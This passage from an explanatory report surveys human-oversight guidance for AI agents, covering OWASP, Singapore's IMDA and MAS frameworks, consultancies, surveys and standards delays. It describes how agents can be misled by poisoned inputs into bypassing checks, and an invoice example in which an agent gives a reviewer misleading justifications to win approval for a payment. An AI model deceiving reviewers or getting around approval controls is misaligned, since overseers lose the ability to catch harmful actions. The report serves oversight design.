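Only the last of the three changes involves a human check, and it is the weakest because it works only while the user pays attention. A read-only tool prevents the theft whether or not the user is paying attention. A team should therefore remove unneeded functions and permissions before designing an approval step. Removing them also leaves fewer requests for people to review.

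OWASP recommends human approval for high-impact actions. For an application that posts on social media for a user, OWASP says the approval routine belongs in the tool that does the posting. Developers should not rely on the language model to decide whether an action is allowed, because an attacker who can mislead the model could then bypass the check.

OWASP published a separate list of risks for agents in December 2025. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, it includes agents misusing legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs, and agents reusing or leaking inherited credentials. The risk most relevant to human-in-the-loop design is "human-agent trust exploitation". In announcing the list, OWASP (2025) wrote that "confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions".

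Unlike most design guidelines, this entry treats the reviewer as a possible target. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a supplier's invoice. The agent asks a finance clerk to approve a payment, explaining that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent has verified the new account. If the approval screen shows only this explanation, the clerk is relying on text that the attacker influenced. The screen should also show the old and new account numbers, taken directly from the company's records.

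OWASP says the risks on its agent list come from real experience, not theory. It names incidents next to some of them, such as an agent failure at the coding platform Replit, but none next to the entry on trust exploitation. The lists are good for finding weaknesses a team has overlooked, but they don't show how often each one occurs or how much a given countermeasure reduces it.

### Singapore's frameworks for agents

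Singapore has published some of the most specific government guidance on agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's regulator for media and digital infrastructure, released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and version 1.5 in May. The framework is voluntary and applies to organisations in any sector.

In the January text, IMDA writes that organisations have to adapt "human-in-the-loop" to address automation bias, which has become a bigger concern as agents become more capable. It recommends that organisations define checkpoints where a person must approve significant steps, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly audit whether human oversight remains effective. It also asks organisations to define who is responsible for what, internally and among outside vendors, because several parties may be involved in one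 agent.

The recommendation to audit sets this framework apart from most design guidelines. An approval step that works at first may become a formality within six months, once reviewers have seen hundreds of correct requests. An organisation that follows IMDA's advice should notice this if its audit checks whether reviewers stop bad actions, not just whether they clicked "approve".

Version 1.5 drew on industry feedback and, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), added best practices and case studies of how organisations have dealt with automation bias, third-party agents and multi-agent systems. Case studies show a team how another company organised its checkpoints, but they count as evidence that the practice works only if they also report what the checkpoints caught and missed.

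### Singapore's guidance for banks and insurers

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in Singapore also have guidelines on AI risk management, issued on 7 October 2026 by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor. MAS guidelines are not law, and breaking one is not an offence, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk, so in practice a bank cannot treat them as optional.

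The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that firms' boards and senior management must oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, and that firms remain accountable for AI from third parties. Firms should apply controls such as human oversight, testing and monitoring in proportion to risk, and review them regularly. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over the AI life cycle on 7 October 2028.

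According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, the guidelines require only basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential information, if poor performance is unlikely to have a material adverse impact. Such uses can include drafting and proofreading emails, summarising internal meeting notes and designing marketing materials. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need much stricter controls. Firms must also keep an inventory of their AI uses that names the people accountable.

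This division depends on the use, so the same writing tool can fall on either side. A bank could let employees use it to draft meeting invitations without a formal review. But if they use it to write letters explaining why the bank refused a loan, an invented reason could harm a customer, and skipping the review would be hard to justify.

MAS plans to consult the financial sector in 2027 on further guidance for agents. Until then, firms can refer to Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework that MAS developed with banks and financial technology companies and published in July 2026. Its checks take place while the agent is working. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. A supplier that advertises "SAFR compliance" is therefore not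 claiming MAS approval.

SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. According to Fintech News Singapore, the software checks the agent's identity, its authority, the institution's controls and the risk thresholds before an action goes through. A component called the disposition engine then selects one of four outcomes, and a tamper-evident log records the proposed action, the rules applied and the result. The table illustrates the outcomes with a hypothetical agent that pays a company's suppliers, using invented amounts.

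| Outcome | Example | Position of the human |
|---|---|---|
| Approve automatically | S$200 to a supplier the company pays every month | Out of the loop |
| Proceed, with a flag for monitoring | S$400 to the same supplier, twice the usual amount | May look at the payment, possibly after it has gone out |
| Send for human review | S$80,000 to a new account | In the loop |
| Reject | Any payment to a blocked account | Not needed for this payment |

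For a product team, the most useful idea in SAFR is that software sorts the actions and sends only some of them to people. This should reduce the number of requests, but it shifts much of the responsibility to whoever sets the rules. The institution has to choose the threshold for review itself, and if it chooses S$100,000, the S$80,000 payment to a new account may never reach a person.

A firm can build SAFR into an agent, which then produces a governance record before each action. Alternatively, it can put a gateway in front of an existing agent to intercept its requests to other systems. The gateway is easier to add to a product the firm bought, but it can only stop requests that pass through it, so the firm must also close any other route the agent could take to the payment system.

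The SAFR paper includes use cases from firms such as Mastercard, Visa, OCBC and Manulife, which suggest that large financial firms find the design workable. But companies that sell or deploy agents have an interest in presenting their controls well, so independent results would be stronger evidence.

Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* lists two more documents for Singapore's financial sector, both from March 2026. One is a toolkit from MAS, with a handbook and case studies from financial firms. The other is a handbook on guardrails for generative AI in banking, from a committee of the Association of Banks in Singapore. These are a good starting point for a bank that needs examples of how others work.

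Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important than focusing on an individual reviewer. They have a point, because a firm that answers for every wrong payment has more reason to fix a weak approval step than one that can blame the clerk. But accountability takes effect mostly after something has gone wrong, so a payment that nobody can recall still needs a control beforehand, either a person or a hard limit in the software.

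### Consultancies and vendors

Guidance from consultancies covers the organisation around the reviewer more than design guidelines do. BCG, for example, argues that many companies rely on human oversight without designing it, and several of the causes it lists are organisational. Managers often have to meet efficiency targets that leave too little time for thorough review. Employees have to go through tedious steps to report an error, and some companies require them to accept the output. Reviewers check whether an answer is accurate but don't know what the system is meant for, so they let through accurate answers to questions outside its purpose.

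It advises companies to give reviewers a written procedure that includes warning signs, and to specify what qualifications reviewers need. For example, a skilled claims adjuster should check a system that processes insurance claims. An AI system should also present evidence for and against its own output. For a permit application, it would show that both required documents are there but that one may be incomplete.

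BCG also recommends comparing how often reviewers reject output with how often tests found it to be wrong. In its example, a company expects 20% of answers to be incorrect, but reviewers flag only 5%. Even if every flag is right, the reviewers have then caught at most

0.05 / 0.20 = 25%

of the faulty answers. The real catch rate could be lower, since some flags may concern sound answers. The calculation assumes that the system makes errors as often in use as it did in testing, which may not be true. The firm itself notes that a gap between the two rates can also point to a change in the system's performance.

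BCG sells this kind of advice, and most of its claims rest on its own experience. It writes that occasional planted errors are often enough to keep reviewers careful, but gives no figures. It also cites a December 2023 case at the EU's Court of Justice as one in which people relied so heavily on credit scores that their decisions were effectively automated. The court ruled more narrowly that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Teams can use consultancies for ideas, but should rely on the judgment or a lawyer for legal conclusions.

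Design guidelines also rarely cover cost. In the Business Times opinion piece *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounted for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20 to 25% for the language model. If these figures are right, halving the cost of oversight would save about three times as much as halving the cost of the model. The figures are second-hand, and they describe a single agent, so the split may be very different for other products.

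The figures do help explain why companies want fewer approvals. Pan argues that human approval should follow the risk, and that a checkpoint may remain necessary for accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. His argument is reasonable, though MongoDB benefits when companies deploy more agents. He also writes that there is no single formula for judging whether a checkpoint works.

### What practitioners report

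Interviews and surveys show that teams rely heavily on human checks, whatever guidance they follow. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Pan and colleagues at several universities and companies, combines a survey of 306 practitioners with 20 case studies. The researchers found that 68% of production agents carry out at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and that for 74%, developers depend mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work.

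The ten-step figure describes current practice and is a poor basis for a design limit. An agent can delete a database in one step or search a library harmlessly for fifty. The survey shows that many teams closely limit their agents, but not that ten steps is safer than twenty. The answers are also from 2025, and agents have become considerably more capable since.

The earlier finding that human in the loop is today's default comes from *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, which is based on interviews in March and April 2026 with 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defence, telecommunications and government. One bank requires a human in the loop for every AI system, with the model making suggestions and a user approving them.

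Several participants explained why this is hard to keep up. A developer of crew-planning software for airlines described output that is right eight times out of ten, with no reliable way to tell which two are wrong. A reviewer therefore has to check all ten. Participants across the enterprise software companies in the study said that validation falls on people and is growing faster than their capacity to review. Some have begun to use a second model to check the first. This may reduce the work, but both models can miss the same errors.

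According to the interviews, banks and car makers mostly take their rules from regulators and standards bodies, while software service companies without a sector regulator write their own, often after employees have started using the tools. In one national government's digital services team, about 94% of development staff used generative AI daily while its policies were still being written.

The researchers chose participants for variety and seniority, so the 18 interviews can't show how common any practice is across industry. The study is also mainly about software development. Its finding on the default carries some weight because it is consistent with the larger survey. Neither study measured how many faulty outputs the reviewers caught.

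For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), Yildirim and colleagues interviewed 31 practitioners, including designers and product managers, about Google's guidebook. The practitioners used it to solve design problems. They also used it to learn about AI, communicate with colleagues in other roles and write guidelines for their own companies. They wanted more help deciding, early on, which problems suit AI.

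These interviews predate the spread of generative products, and some of the researchers worked at Google. The findings still suggest that published guidelines can realistically give designers, engineers and lawyers shared terms and serve as a first draft of a company's own rules. The company then has to add what only it can know, such as which actions its agent can take and the consequences of a mistake.

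### Where the sources agree

| Subject | What the sources recommend | How far they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Matching review to risk | IMDA: approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. MAS: controls in proportion to risk. BCG: more review for riskier decisions | Broad agreement |
| Easy correction | Microsoft: easy dismissal and correction. SAP: pause, correct or override. Adobe Design: plans the user can edit | Broad agreement among design guidelines |
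| Records | SAP: a record of outputs. SAFR: a log of each decision. MAS: an inventory of AI uses | Agreement that records are necessary, but not on what to record |
| Named responsibility | MAS: accountable people in the inventory. IMDA: defined responsibilities, including vendors' | Agreement among public authorities. Design guidelines say little about it |
| Purpose of explanations | SAP: to increase trust. IBM: appropriate trust. BCG: evidence for and against | Disagreement |
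| Thresholds for review | SAFR: risk thresholds chosen by each institution | No common figure |
| Reviewer workload | BCG: include review time in the business case | No common limit on cases per person |
| Who reviews | Design guidelines: usually the user. BCG: someone with relevant experience | Different assumptions |
| Checking the reviewers | IMDA: regular audits. BCG: rejection rates and planted errors | Similar aim, no common pass mark |

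The documents agree, but this is somewhat weaker evidence than their number suggests because they are not fully independent. Microsoft's researchers compiled their guidelines from existing recommendations, and later authors had Microsoft's work to draw on. MAS had a part in SAFR, the toolkit and the guidelines. Matching review to risk has the strongest support, because a security organisation, public authorities and a consultancy all recommend it for different reasons. However, none of these sources shows how much harm it prevents.

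Who reviews an agent's work deserves more attention than it gets. If a customer asks a shopping agent to find a flight, the customer is the obvious person to approve the booking. If a bank's agent decides on a customer's complaint, the customer can't act as the bank's reviewer. A team that applies a design guideline to the second case has to replace "the user" with a particular employee and give that employee the time and authority to disagree with the agent.

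### Which source to follow first

When sources differ, a team should prioritize those with the most authority over its product. The steps below use the example of a bank in Singapore whose customer-service agent drafts replies and waives card fees.

1. **Binding rules.** The bank lists the laws and contracts that apply to each action. A contract can make a voluntary standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 binding. For a high-risk system in the EU, this step includes Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act once they apply.
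2. **Sector guidance.** The MAS guidelines come next because the bank's supervisor will expect to see them followed. SAFR and IMDA's framework can help with the structure of the checkpoint. A company without a sector regulator can use IMDA's framework directly, even outside Singapore.
3. **Design guidelines.** The bank now knows which fee waivers need approval and can design the screen. Microsoft's guidelines cover correction, and IBM's add the possibility of deliberate friction. OWASP's lists belong here too, since they may reveal that the agent has permissions it doesn't need.
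4. **Vendor documentation.** This explains what the software can do, for instance whether it can pause before a particular action. It should not decide what the bank allows, because the vendor chose the default settings without knowing the bank's customers or obligations.

Vendor documentation has the least authority, but engineers should read it early to find out what the software can do. If the agent can't pause for approval before waiving a fee, the bank should still require approval, and either remove the agent's permission to waive fees or put a gateway in front of the payment system.

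The documents leave some decisions open, such as the amount above which an employee must approve a waiver. The bank has to choose a figure and should record the reason for it, the person responsible and the date of the next review. If it starts with S$50, for example, it should record whether that figure came from past complaints, a test or a guess.

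## Why written guidance trails the products

Standards bodies need more than two years to produce a public draft on human oversight, and AI companies replace their models several times in that period. The European committee also had a deadline it was very unlikely to meet, too few people who could write the text, and little research to draw on. These causes matter to a product team because they affect different kinds of guidance. Some advice is missing because its authors haven't finished, some because nobody has the evidence for it, and some because no single rule could fit every product.

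### How an international standard takes shape

ISO/IEC 42105, the international guidance on human oversight, is a typical case. ISO/IEC started the project on 21 August 2023. In November 2024, a status list from BIS, India's standards body, still showed it at the early stage in which a working group writes the text. ISO (2025) explains the purpose of each later stage in its monthly bulletin.

| Stage | Purpose | Date for ISO/IEC 42105 |
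|---|---|---|
| Committee draft | The technical committee studies the text until its members reach consensus | Ballot opened on 20 December 2024 |
| Draft international standard | National standards bodies vote, and at least 75% of those voting must approve | Ballot from 24 November 2025 to 16 February 2026 |
| Final draft | The same bodies confirm the result, again with 75% | No date in the German catalogue |

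The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, lists the vote that ended in February 2026 as the "final ballot". That label is easy to misread because the final draft comes after the vote.

The project was two and a half years old when that vote ended, and the twelve weeks of voting made up about 9% of that time. Even if the ballot on the committee draft lasted equally long, voting took less than a fifth of the total, so most of the time went into writing the text, discussing it and answering comments. Administrative steps also add some weeks. For example, ISO registered a draft standard on AI logging on 17 September 2025, but the November 2025 issue of ETUC's newsletter gave 18 November as the opening date for the vote, because ISO first had to allow time for translation.

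A single authority can be much faster. Singapore's IMDA revised its framework for agents in about four months. It did not have to persuade three quarters of the world's voting standards bodies, but its framework is only guidance from one country. A team that wants current advice will usually have to accept advice that is less widely agreed.

### Why the European standards missed their dates

CEN and CENELEC set up their AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems to be delivered by April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that CEN and CENELEC missed this deadline and then an extended one in August 2025.

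The text on human oversight moved twice. It began on 9 April 2024 as a section of Part 1 of the trustworthiness series. The catalogue entry for Part 1 gives 12 February 2025 as the due date for the public enquiry, when anyone in a member country can comment. In December 2025 the committee still planned to send logging, transparency and human oversight to enquiry together on 23 January 2026. By March 2026 the Serbian catalogue listed a new Part 3 for transparency and human oversight, and DIN says human oversight became a separate project on 29 May. The draft reached the public in August, 28 months after work began, compared with 27 months for ISO/IEC 42105 to reach the equivalent stage.

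At the committee's November 2025 meeting, the Commission attributed the delay largely to a shortage of technical expertise, according to the December issue of ETUC's newsletter. An undated post in the adamleonsmith newsletter mentions the standards bodies' limited resources and the difficulty of reaching agreement in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory.

A very large committee can still lack expertise. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November meeting, but attending takes much less time and knowledge than drafting a testable requirement. According to the same meeting's notes on the dataset standard, the group needed more contributions. Adding members would probably have made agreement harder, and few of them would have written drafts.

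A deeper problem, according to the same post, is that the EU asked for standards on subjects with no existing state of the art, so the committee had no accepted practice to write down. For oversight, someone has to decide what counts as an adequate test for automation bias before an auditor can check whether a provider has run it. Existing international work could fill only some of the gaps. In 2024 the committee declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC, according to ETUC's September issue that year, which left it with more text to write itself.

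A harmonised standard also has to work as a route to legal compliance, so the Commission checks each draft before the public enquiry. A company can publish a design guideline without this step. When the Commission reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity, it found so many necessary improvements that the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite.

AI's pace can't be the main cause of these delays, because standards for much slower industries have also been late. The adamleonsmith post cites the European cement standard, which has been under revision for over a decade. It also describes how nearly all radio equipment manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment of certain cybersecurity duties until the EU harmonised the relevant standards in 2025.

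The original deadline is also partly to blame. The Commission gave the AI committee 23 months, about a third of the six years that a European standard takes on average. Reforms the Commission proposed in October 2026 would cut that average only to four years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The first of the requested standards, on quality management, came out 41 months after the request, which was past the deadline but still faster than average.

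Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) describes missing standards and unprepared national authorities as the practical reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The Commission had first proposed that these duties should apply only once standards and other support tools were available, but the final law sets fixed dates. If the oversight standard is delayed again, providers of high-risk systems will still have to meet Article 14 from December 2027.

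### The dispute over the fast track

In October 2025, the technical boards that supervise the committees adopted exceptional measures that let a draft skip the formal vote. CEN and CENELEC also asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each text for information and final comments.

Several committee members objected to the fast-tracking, warning that a smaller group of authors and fewer steps would weaken consensus and could seriously harm standardisation, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS. The briefing lists trustworthiness, datasets and bias as the subjects of the fast-tracked drafts. Human oversight is part of the trustworthiness series.

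Consensus is useful here because participants know different things. Suppose a draft lets a provider rely on a supervisor who responds to alerts within ten minutes. A software company may know that the alert arrives in seconds, while a trade union may know that the supervisor also answers the telephone and so may not respond in time. If the union's expert sees the draft only at the final comment stage, the requirement may already be too settled to change.

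CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. The committee's chair also prepared an implementation plan to take account of the concerns.

The quality management standard gives some evidence of how well the enquiry works as a safeguard. Its working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025. In the enquiry that closed in January 2026, the draft received 1,288 comments and failed on both the number of national members in favour and the count weighted by population. After the committee worked through the comments, CEN and CENELEC published the standard in October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal, so it gives a presumption of conformity for quality management but not for human oversight.

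This supports the defenders on one point, since national members can and do stop drafts they consider inadequate. But it also shows that a full working group can agree on a text that much of Europe rejects, and a small drafting group is more likely to make that mistake. The objection is strongest for drafts that pass, because drafters may defer useful comments to the next edition, which can take a long time, as the cement standard shows.

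Outsiders also find it hard to follow JTC 21's work. The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, received a complaint about the lack of public access to the committee's agendas, minutes and composition. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If designers could read early drafts without joining a national committee, they could use the settled parts long before publication and point out requirements that don't work.

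### What changed while the committees were writing

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes, about a sixtyfold increase. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, five months before work on ISO/IEC 42105 began, and GPT-5 in August 2025, three months before the standard's draft went to a vote.

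A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%, which would still leave a rise of nearly fiftyfold. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models of spring 2026 had already reached that range. A 50% success rate is also far too low for unsupervised work, so a team cannot use the series to decide when to remove a check.

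The length of a task affects how a reviewer can check it. The simplest way to check a task of three and a half minutes is to do it again and compare the results. Nobody will repeat three and a half hours of work to approve it, so the reviewer needs another method, such as checking selected steps or testing the result. Guidance from 2023 to "verify the output" was reasonable for short answers but gives little help with long agent tasks.

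What people check has also changed, from chat answers to drafts and then to agents' actions. Advice on reading a draft doesn't cover how a supervisor should judge an agent's permissions.

Standards bodies have been slow to define even the basic terms. ISO and IEC published their main standard on AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022. According to ETUC's newsletters, national members approved an amendment on generative AI, with comments, only towards the end of 2025, when an amendment on agentic AI was still a future project. By then, researchers had surveyed more than 300 practitioners about their agents. Committees will have trouble writing requirements for supervising agents without an agreed definition of the term.

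Guidance can avoid this problem by covering AI systems in general, as both oversight drafts do. A duty to provide a way to stop the system applies equally to a chatbot and an agent, but a designer still has to work out where a particular agent can safely stop. Fast change in products explains why detailed rules are missing or outdated, but not why an organisation needs years to write down that someone must be responsible for stopping the agent.

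### Why the evidence is thin

A standard for human checks should ideally specify which designs help people catch errors. To find out, researchers have to recruit reviewers, give them faulty and sound outputs, compare designs, and publish the results. By then, the company behind the tested model has often replaced it.

How well a study's findings apply to newer models depends on what the researchers measured. Reviewers in an experiment might catch 70% of the errors in an older model's summaries, mostly because the model invented names that were easy to look up. If a newer model gets the names right but leaves out an important exception, the 70% may no longer apply. A finding about the reviewers, such as that they open fewer source documents late in a shift, is more likely to carry over. When a study reports only an overall catch rate, it is hard to tell how much of the result depends on the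 model and how much on the reviewers.

The vendors with the most relevant data often have little reason to publish it. Their logs may show how long users look at an approval request, how often they reject one, and whether rejections fall after the first week. Outside researchers usually have to build a smaller imitation of the product to study the same behaviour. Vendors could publish totals without revealing customers' work, but a low rejection rate is awkward to advertise because it could mean either that the agent is good or that users are approving requests without reading them.

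Even full access to logs would not show what share of errors reviewers catch. Logs record that a supervisor approved a refund, but not whether the refund was wrong. To measure the catch rate, someone has to examine a sample of cases afterwards or insert known errors.

Weak evidence is probably a better reason to delay guidance than voting procedure is. If a committee set a limit of fifty reviews per hour without evidence, auditors would start checking companies against a guess. But a committee can require companies to test their own reviewers before anyone knows the right limit, so missing research doesn't justify leaving out a testing requirement.

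### Why one rule does not fit every product

A hospital that uses AI to draft radiology reports and a shop that uses it to write advertisements both need someone to check the text. The radiologist has to compare the draft with the scan, because a missed tumour can delay a patient's treatment by months. The marketing employee mainly checks facts, prices and tone, and the shop can correct most mistakes the same afternoon. A rule that two qualified people must read every output independently might give the hospital a useful safeguard, but checking a slogan that way would cost the shop more than the slogan is worth.

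Product type is a poor guide to what human review an output needs. An advertisement for a prescription medicine can mislead patients, while a hospital's parking notice doesn't need medical review. Review rules have to depend on the consequences of an error and the reviewer's ability to detect it, and nobody writing a general standard can know either in advance.

Standards bodies have responded with separate work for some sectors. ETUC's newsletters list joint groups for finance and health care, along with planned work on generative AI in health care. This should eventually produce more specific advice, but sector groups often have to wait for general terms and requirements. In September 2025 the CEN and CENELEC boards also postponed new AI projects not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through their enquiries and the working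 groups have dealt with the comments. This lets the few available experts concentrate on the legal deadline, but it delays projects that meet other needs.

Settings differ too much for one approval threshold to suit them all, and that will not change. The web accessibility rule on contrast works across websites because it depends mainly on human eyesight. There is no comparable number for how much money an agent may spend without a person checking, and committees would not find one by working faster.

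### The case for and against writing rules early

None of these causes justifies ignoring what people already know. Researchers were studying how people share work with automated systems decades before language models, and automation bias still affects reviewers. Better models may make this worse, because a reviewer who sees one error in a thousand cases gets less practice at catching errors than one who sees one in ten. The delay in publishing standards doesn't excuse a company that shows its staff hundreds of identical approval requests a day.

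A committee member makes a similar argument about the law in *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort* ("The delay of the AI Act is a gift. Don't waste it"), a Norwegian opinion piece in Digi.no. The writer says that the requirements have not changed and that the standards will make compliance clearer, not easier, so organisations that prepare now should find their approach consistent with the standards. The writer advises clients on these rules and so has an interest in keeping them. But the point about the requirements is sound, because Article 14 has been public since 2024 and a team can test a stop button without a European standard.

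Early rules also give buyers and workers something to appeal to. A reviewer who gets ten seconds per case has a stronger complaint if a published rule requires adequate time, even if it doesn't say how much. A draft also gets better criticism when people use it than when only a committee reads it.

The case against writing rules early is strongest for detailed interface requirements. Suppose a 2023 standard had required a confirmation click before every action by an AI system. This would have seemed cautious when most products took few actions. Now a coding agent that runs three hundred harmless commands would have to interrupt its user three hundred times, and the user would soon click without reading. A vendor with a better design, such as one that blocks dangerous commands and groups the rest, might fail an audit against the standard.

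A rule that requires a particular screen or number takes longer to correct than to write, because companies have paid to comply with it and customers have put it in contracts. CEN and CENELEC plan to start revising a fast-tracked standard as soon as it is published, which should help. Until they have shown that they can finish a revision quickly, committees should be reluctant to write such rules.

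It is better to write down early what depends on people and organisations, and to hold off on what depends on a product. In related advice, CMS recommends that its clients work on durable measures such as risk management and documentation, so that later changes in the standards require only small adjustments.

### Which guidance ages slowly

How long advice lasts depends mainly on what would have to change to make it wrong. The table applies this to common kinds of advice on human checks, with lifetimes based on judgement rather than measurement.

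| Advice | What would make it outdated | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Expect attention to fall when reviewers see many sound outputs | A change in human behaviour | Very slowly |
| Give a named person the authority and time to refuse | A change in how organisations assign responsibility | Slowly |
| Control irreversible actions more strictly than reversible ones | Little, although new undo functions can move an action from one group to the other | Slowly |
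| Measure how many faulty outputs reviewers catch | Little, although the test cases need replacing | Slowly for the method, quickly for the cases |
| Require approval above a certain amount | New prices, fraud patterns or error rates | Within a year or so |
| Look for particular mistakes, such as invented references | A new model with different weaknesses | Within months |
| Limit an agent to a fixed number of steps | A new model, tool or type of task | Within months |
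| Use a particular permission setting in a product | A software update | Possibly overnight |

Publication date alone is a poor guide to whether guidance is still useful. A 2019 guideline from Microsoft researchers about making corrections easy can still be useful in a product that didn't exist then, while a list of a model's typical errors from last spring may lead reviewers to check for the wrong ones.

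Many documents mix both kinds of advice. A company's policy might say that a supervisor must be able to stop the refund agent, that refunds above €500 need approval, and that the agent often misreads handwritten receipts. If the board approves the whole policy once a year, the statement about receipts will probably be wrong for months. The company can keep the supervisor's authority in the policy and put the €500 threshold and the list of known errors in an appendix that the product team updates whenever the model changes.

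## Deciding which outputs and actions a person must check

To decide what a person must check, a product team lists everything its system can output or do, rates each item by risk, chooses where in the workflow to put the check, and sets the triggers that send a case there. The team then does a short calculation to see whether the harm prevented by checking a type of case is likely to exceed the cost of checking it. The example here is an online shop's support assistant, which answers customers' questions, pays refunds and updates accounts.

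### List and rate what the system can do

The list should contain individual outputs and actions, not whole products. The advisory firm Gartner (2026) warns against putting the same controls on every agent. Strict controls on a simple agent slow work down and lead employees to build their own tools, while loose controls on a powerful agent increase the risk. Gartner sorts whole agents into four levels, from those that can only read data to those that act alone. These levels are too coarse for the support assistant because a person approves every action at the third level, so an employee would have to approve a message about opening hours as well as a large refund.

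Four questions help to rate each item:

- How much harm would an error do?
- Can the company undo it?
- How likely is an error?
- Would anyone notice it?

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework for agents lists factors for judging the first three. Harm depends on how much error is acceptable in the field where the agent is used and on the data and systems it can reach. An action is hard to undo if it creates obligations to other people, as signing a contract or making a sale does. Errors become more likely as the agent gets more freedom, more steps to complete and more exposure to untrusted material such as web pages.

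*The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, argues that the effort of review depends on whether errors can be detected and traced, and that accuracy alone is a poor guide to it. Suppose two assistants each get 2% of replies wrong. One leaves the order number blank when it can't find the order, and the other invents a plausible number. An employee can spot the blank at a glance but has to look up every order to find the invented numbers. The paper suggests two easy tests, running the same input three times and checking whether the passages a system cites exist.

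The ratings for the support assistant might look like this. They are invented for illustration.

| Output or action | Harm if wrong | Can the shop undo it? | Likelihood of error | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply about delivery times | About $40 in goodwill or a lost sale | Yes, with a second message | Low | Usually, because the customer complains |
| Refund of $600 | $600 | Rarely, once the money has gone | Low | Not if the customer received too much |
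| Change of delivery address | A lost parcel | Until dispatch | Medium | Only when the parcel fails to arrive |
| Answer about allergens in a skin cream | Injury | No | Medium | Too late |
| Deletion of an account | Loss of the only record of past orders | No | Low | Possibly months later |

IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, a company that makes business automation software, replaced its internal IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of ticket on the severity of an error, on reversibility, and on whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, now go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer has to approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security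 changes. Other teams should also keep some actions off limits to the agent, because some are too dangerous to hand over even with an approval step. The case study reports licence savings of $121,000 a year but no error rates, so readers cannot tell whether Dayos put the right tickets in each group.

### Choose the place of the check

A Gartner article that @IT (2026) published in Japanese describes four places for a human checkpoint. The examples in the table apply them to the shop.

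| Place | How it works | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | The agent presents its plan and waits for approval | An error would cost more than the delay | A $600 refund |
| During the task | The agent stops when it is unsure and asks | A question costs less than redoing the work | Two customers have the same name |
| Before release | The output exists, but nobody receives it until a person has reviewed it | The product can reliably hold the output back | A reply to a formal complaint |
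| Afterwards, by sampling | A person reviews a share of finished cases | The company can still correct an error | Replies about delivery times |

A check before release is often more convenient than one before each action. The assistant can draft fifty replies overnight without stopping for approval, and an employee can review them in the morning before sending them. This doesn't work for refunds, because paying a refund is both the action and the release.

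Sampling is meant to detect changes in quality, for example after a model update. The sampled replies have already gone out, so sampling cannot protect the customers who received them and is unsuitable as the only check on the allergen answers.

The team also has to decide what happens when nobody is available. IMDA recommends that the system deny an action by default if it cannot reach a supervisor, or if the agent tries something new that no approval policy covers. At the shop, a refund requested at three in the morning would wait until someone starts work.

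### Choose the triggers

The Gartner article also lists five triggers:

1. **Uncertainty:** the model or the surrounding system signals doubt.
2. **Subject:** the case concerns a topic such as a complaint, regulated advice or a legal matter. It goes to a person however confident the agent appears.
3. **Breach of permission:** the agent tries to do something outside its limits. The attempt is itself a reason to look.
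4. **Value:** the action exceeds a preset limit on business impact, for example because it involves a large sum of money, an important change to an account or a large volume of data.
5. **Random sample:** a fixed share of finished cases goes to review whatever their risk.

IMDA adds unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and limits that users set for themselves.

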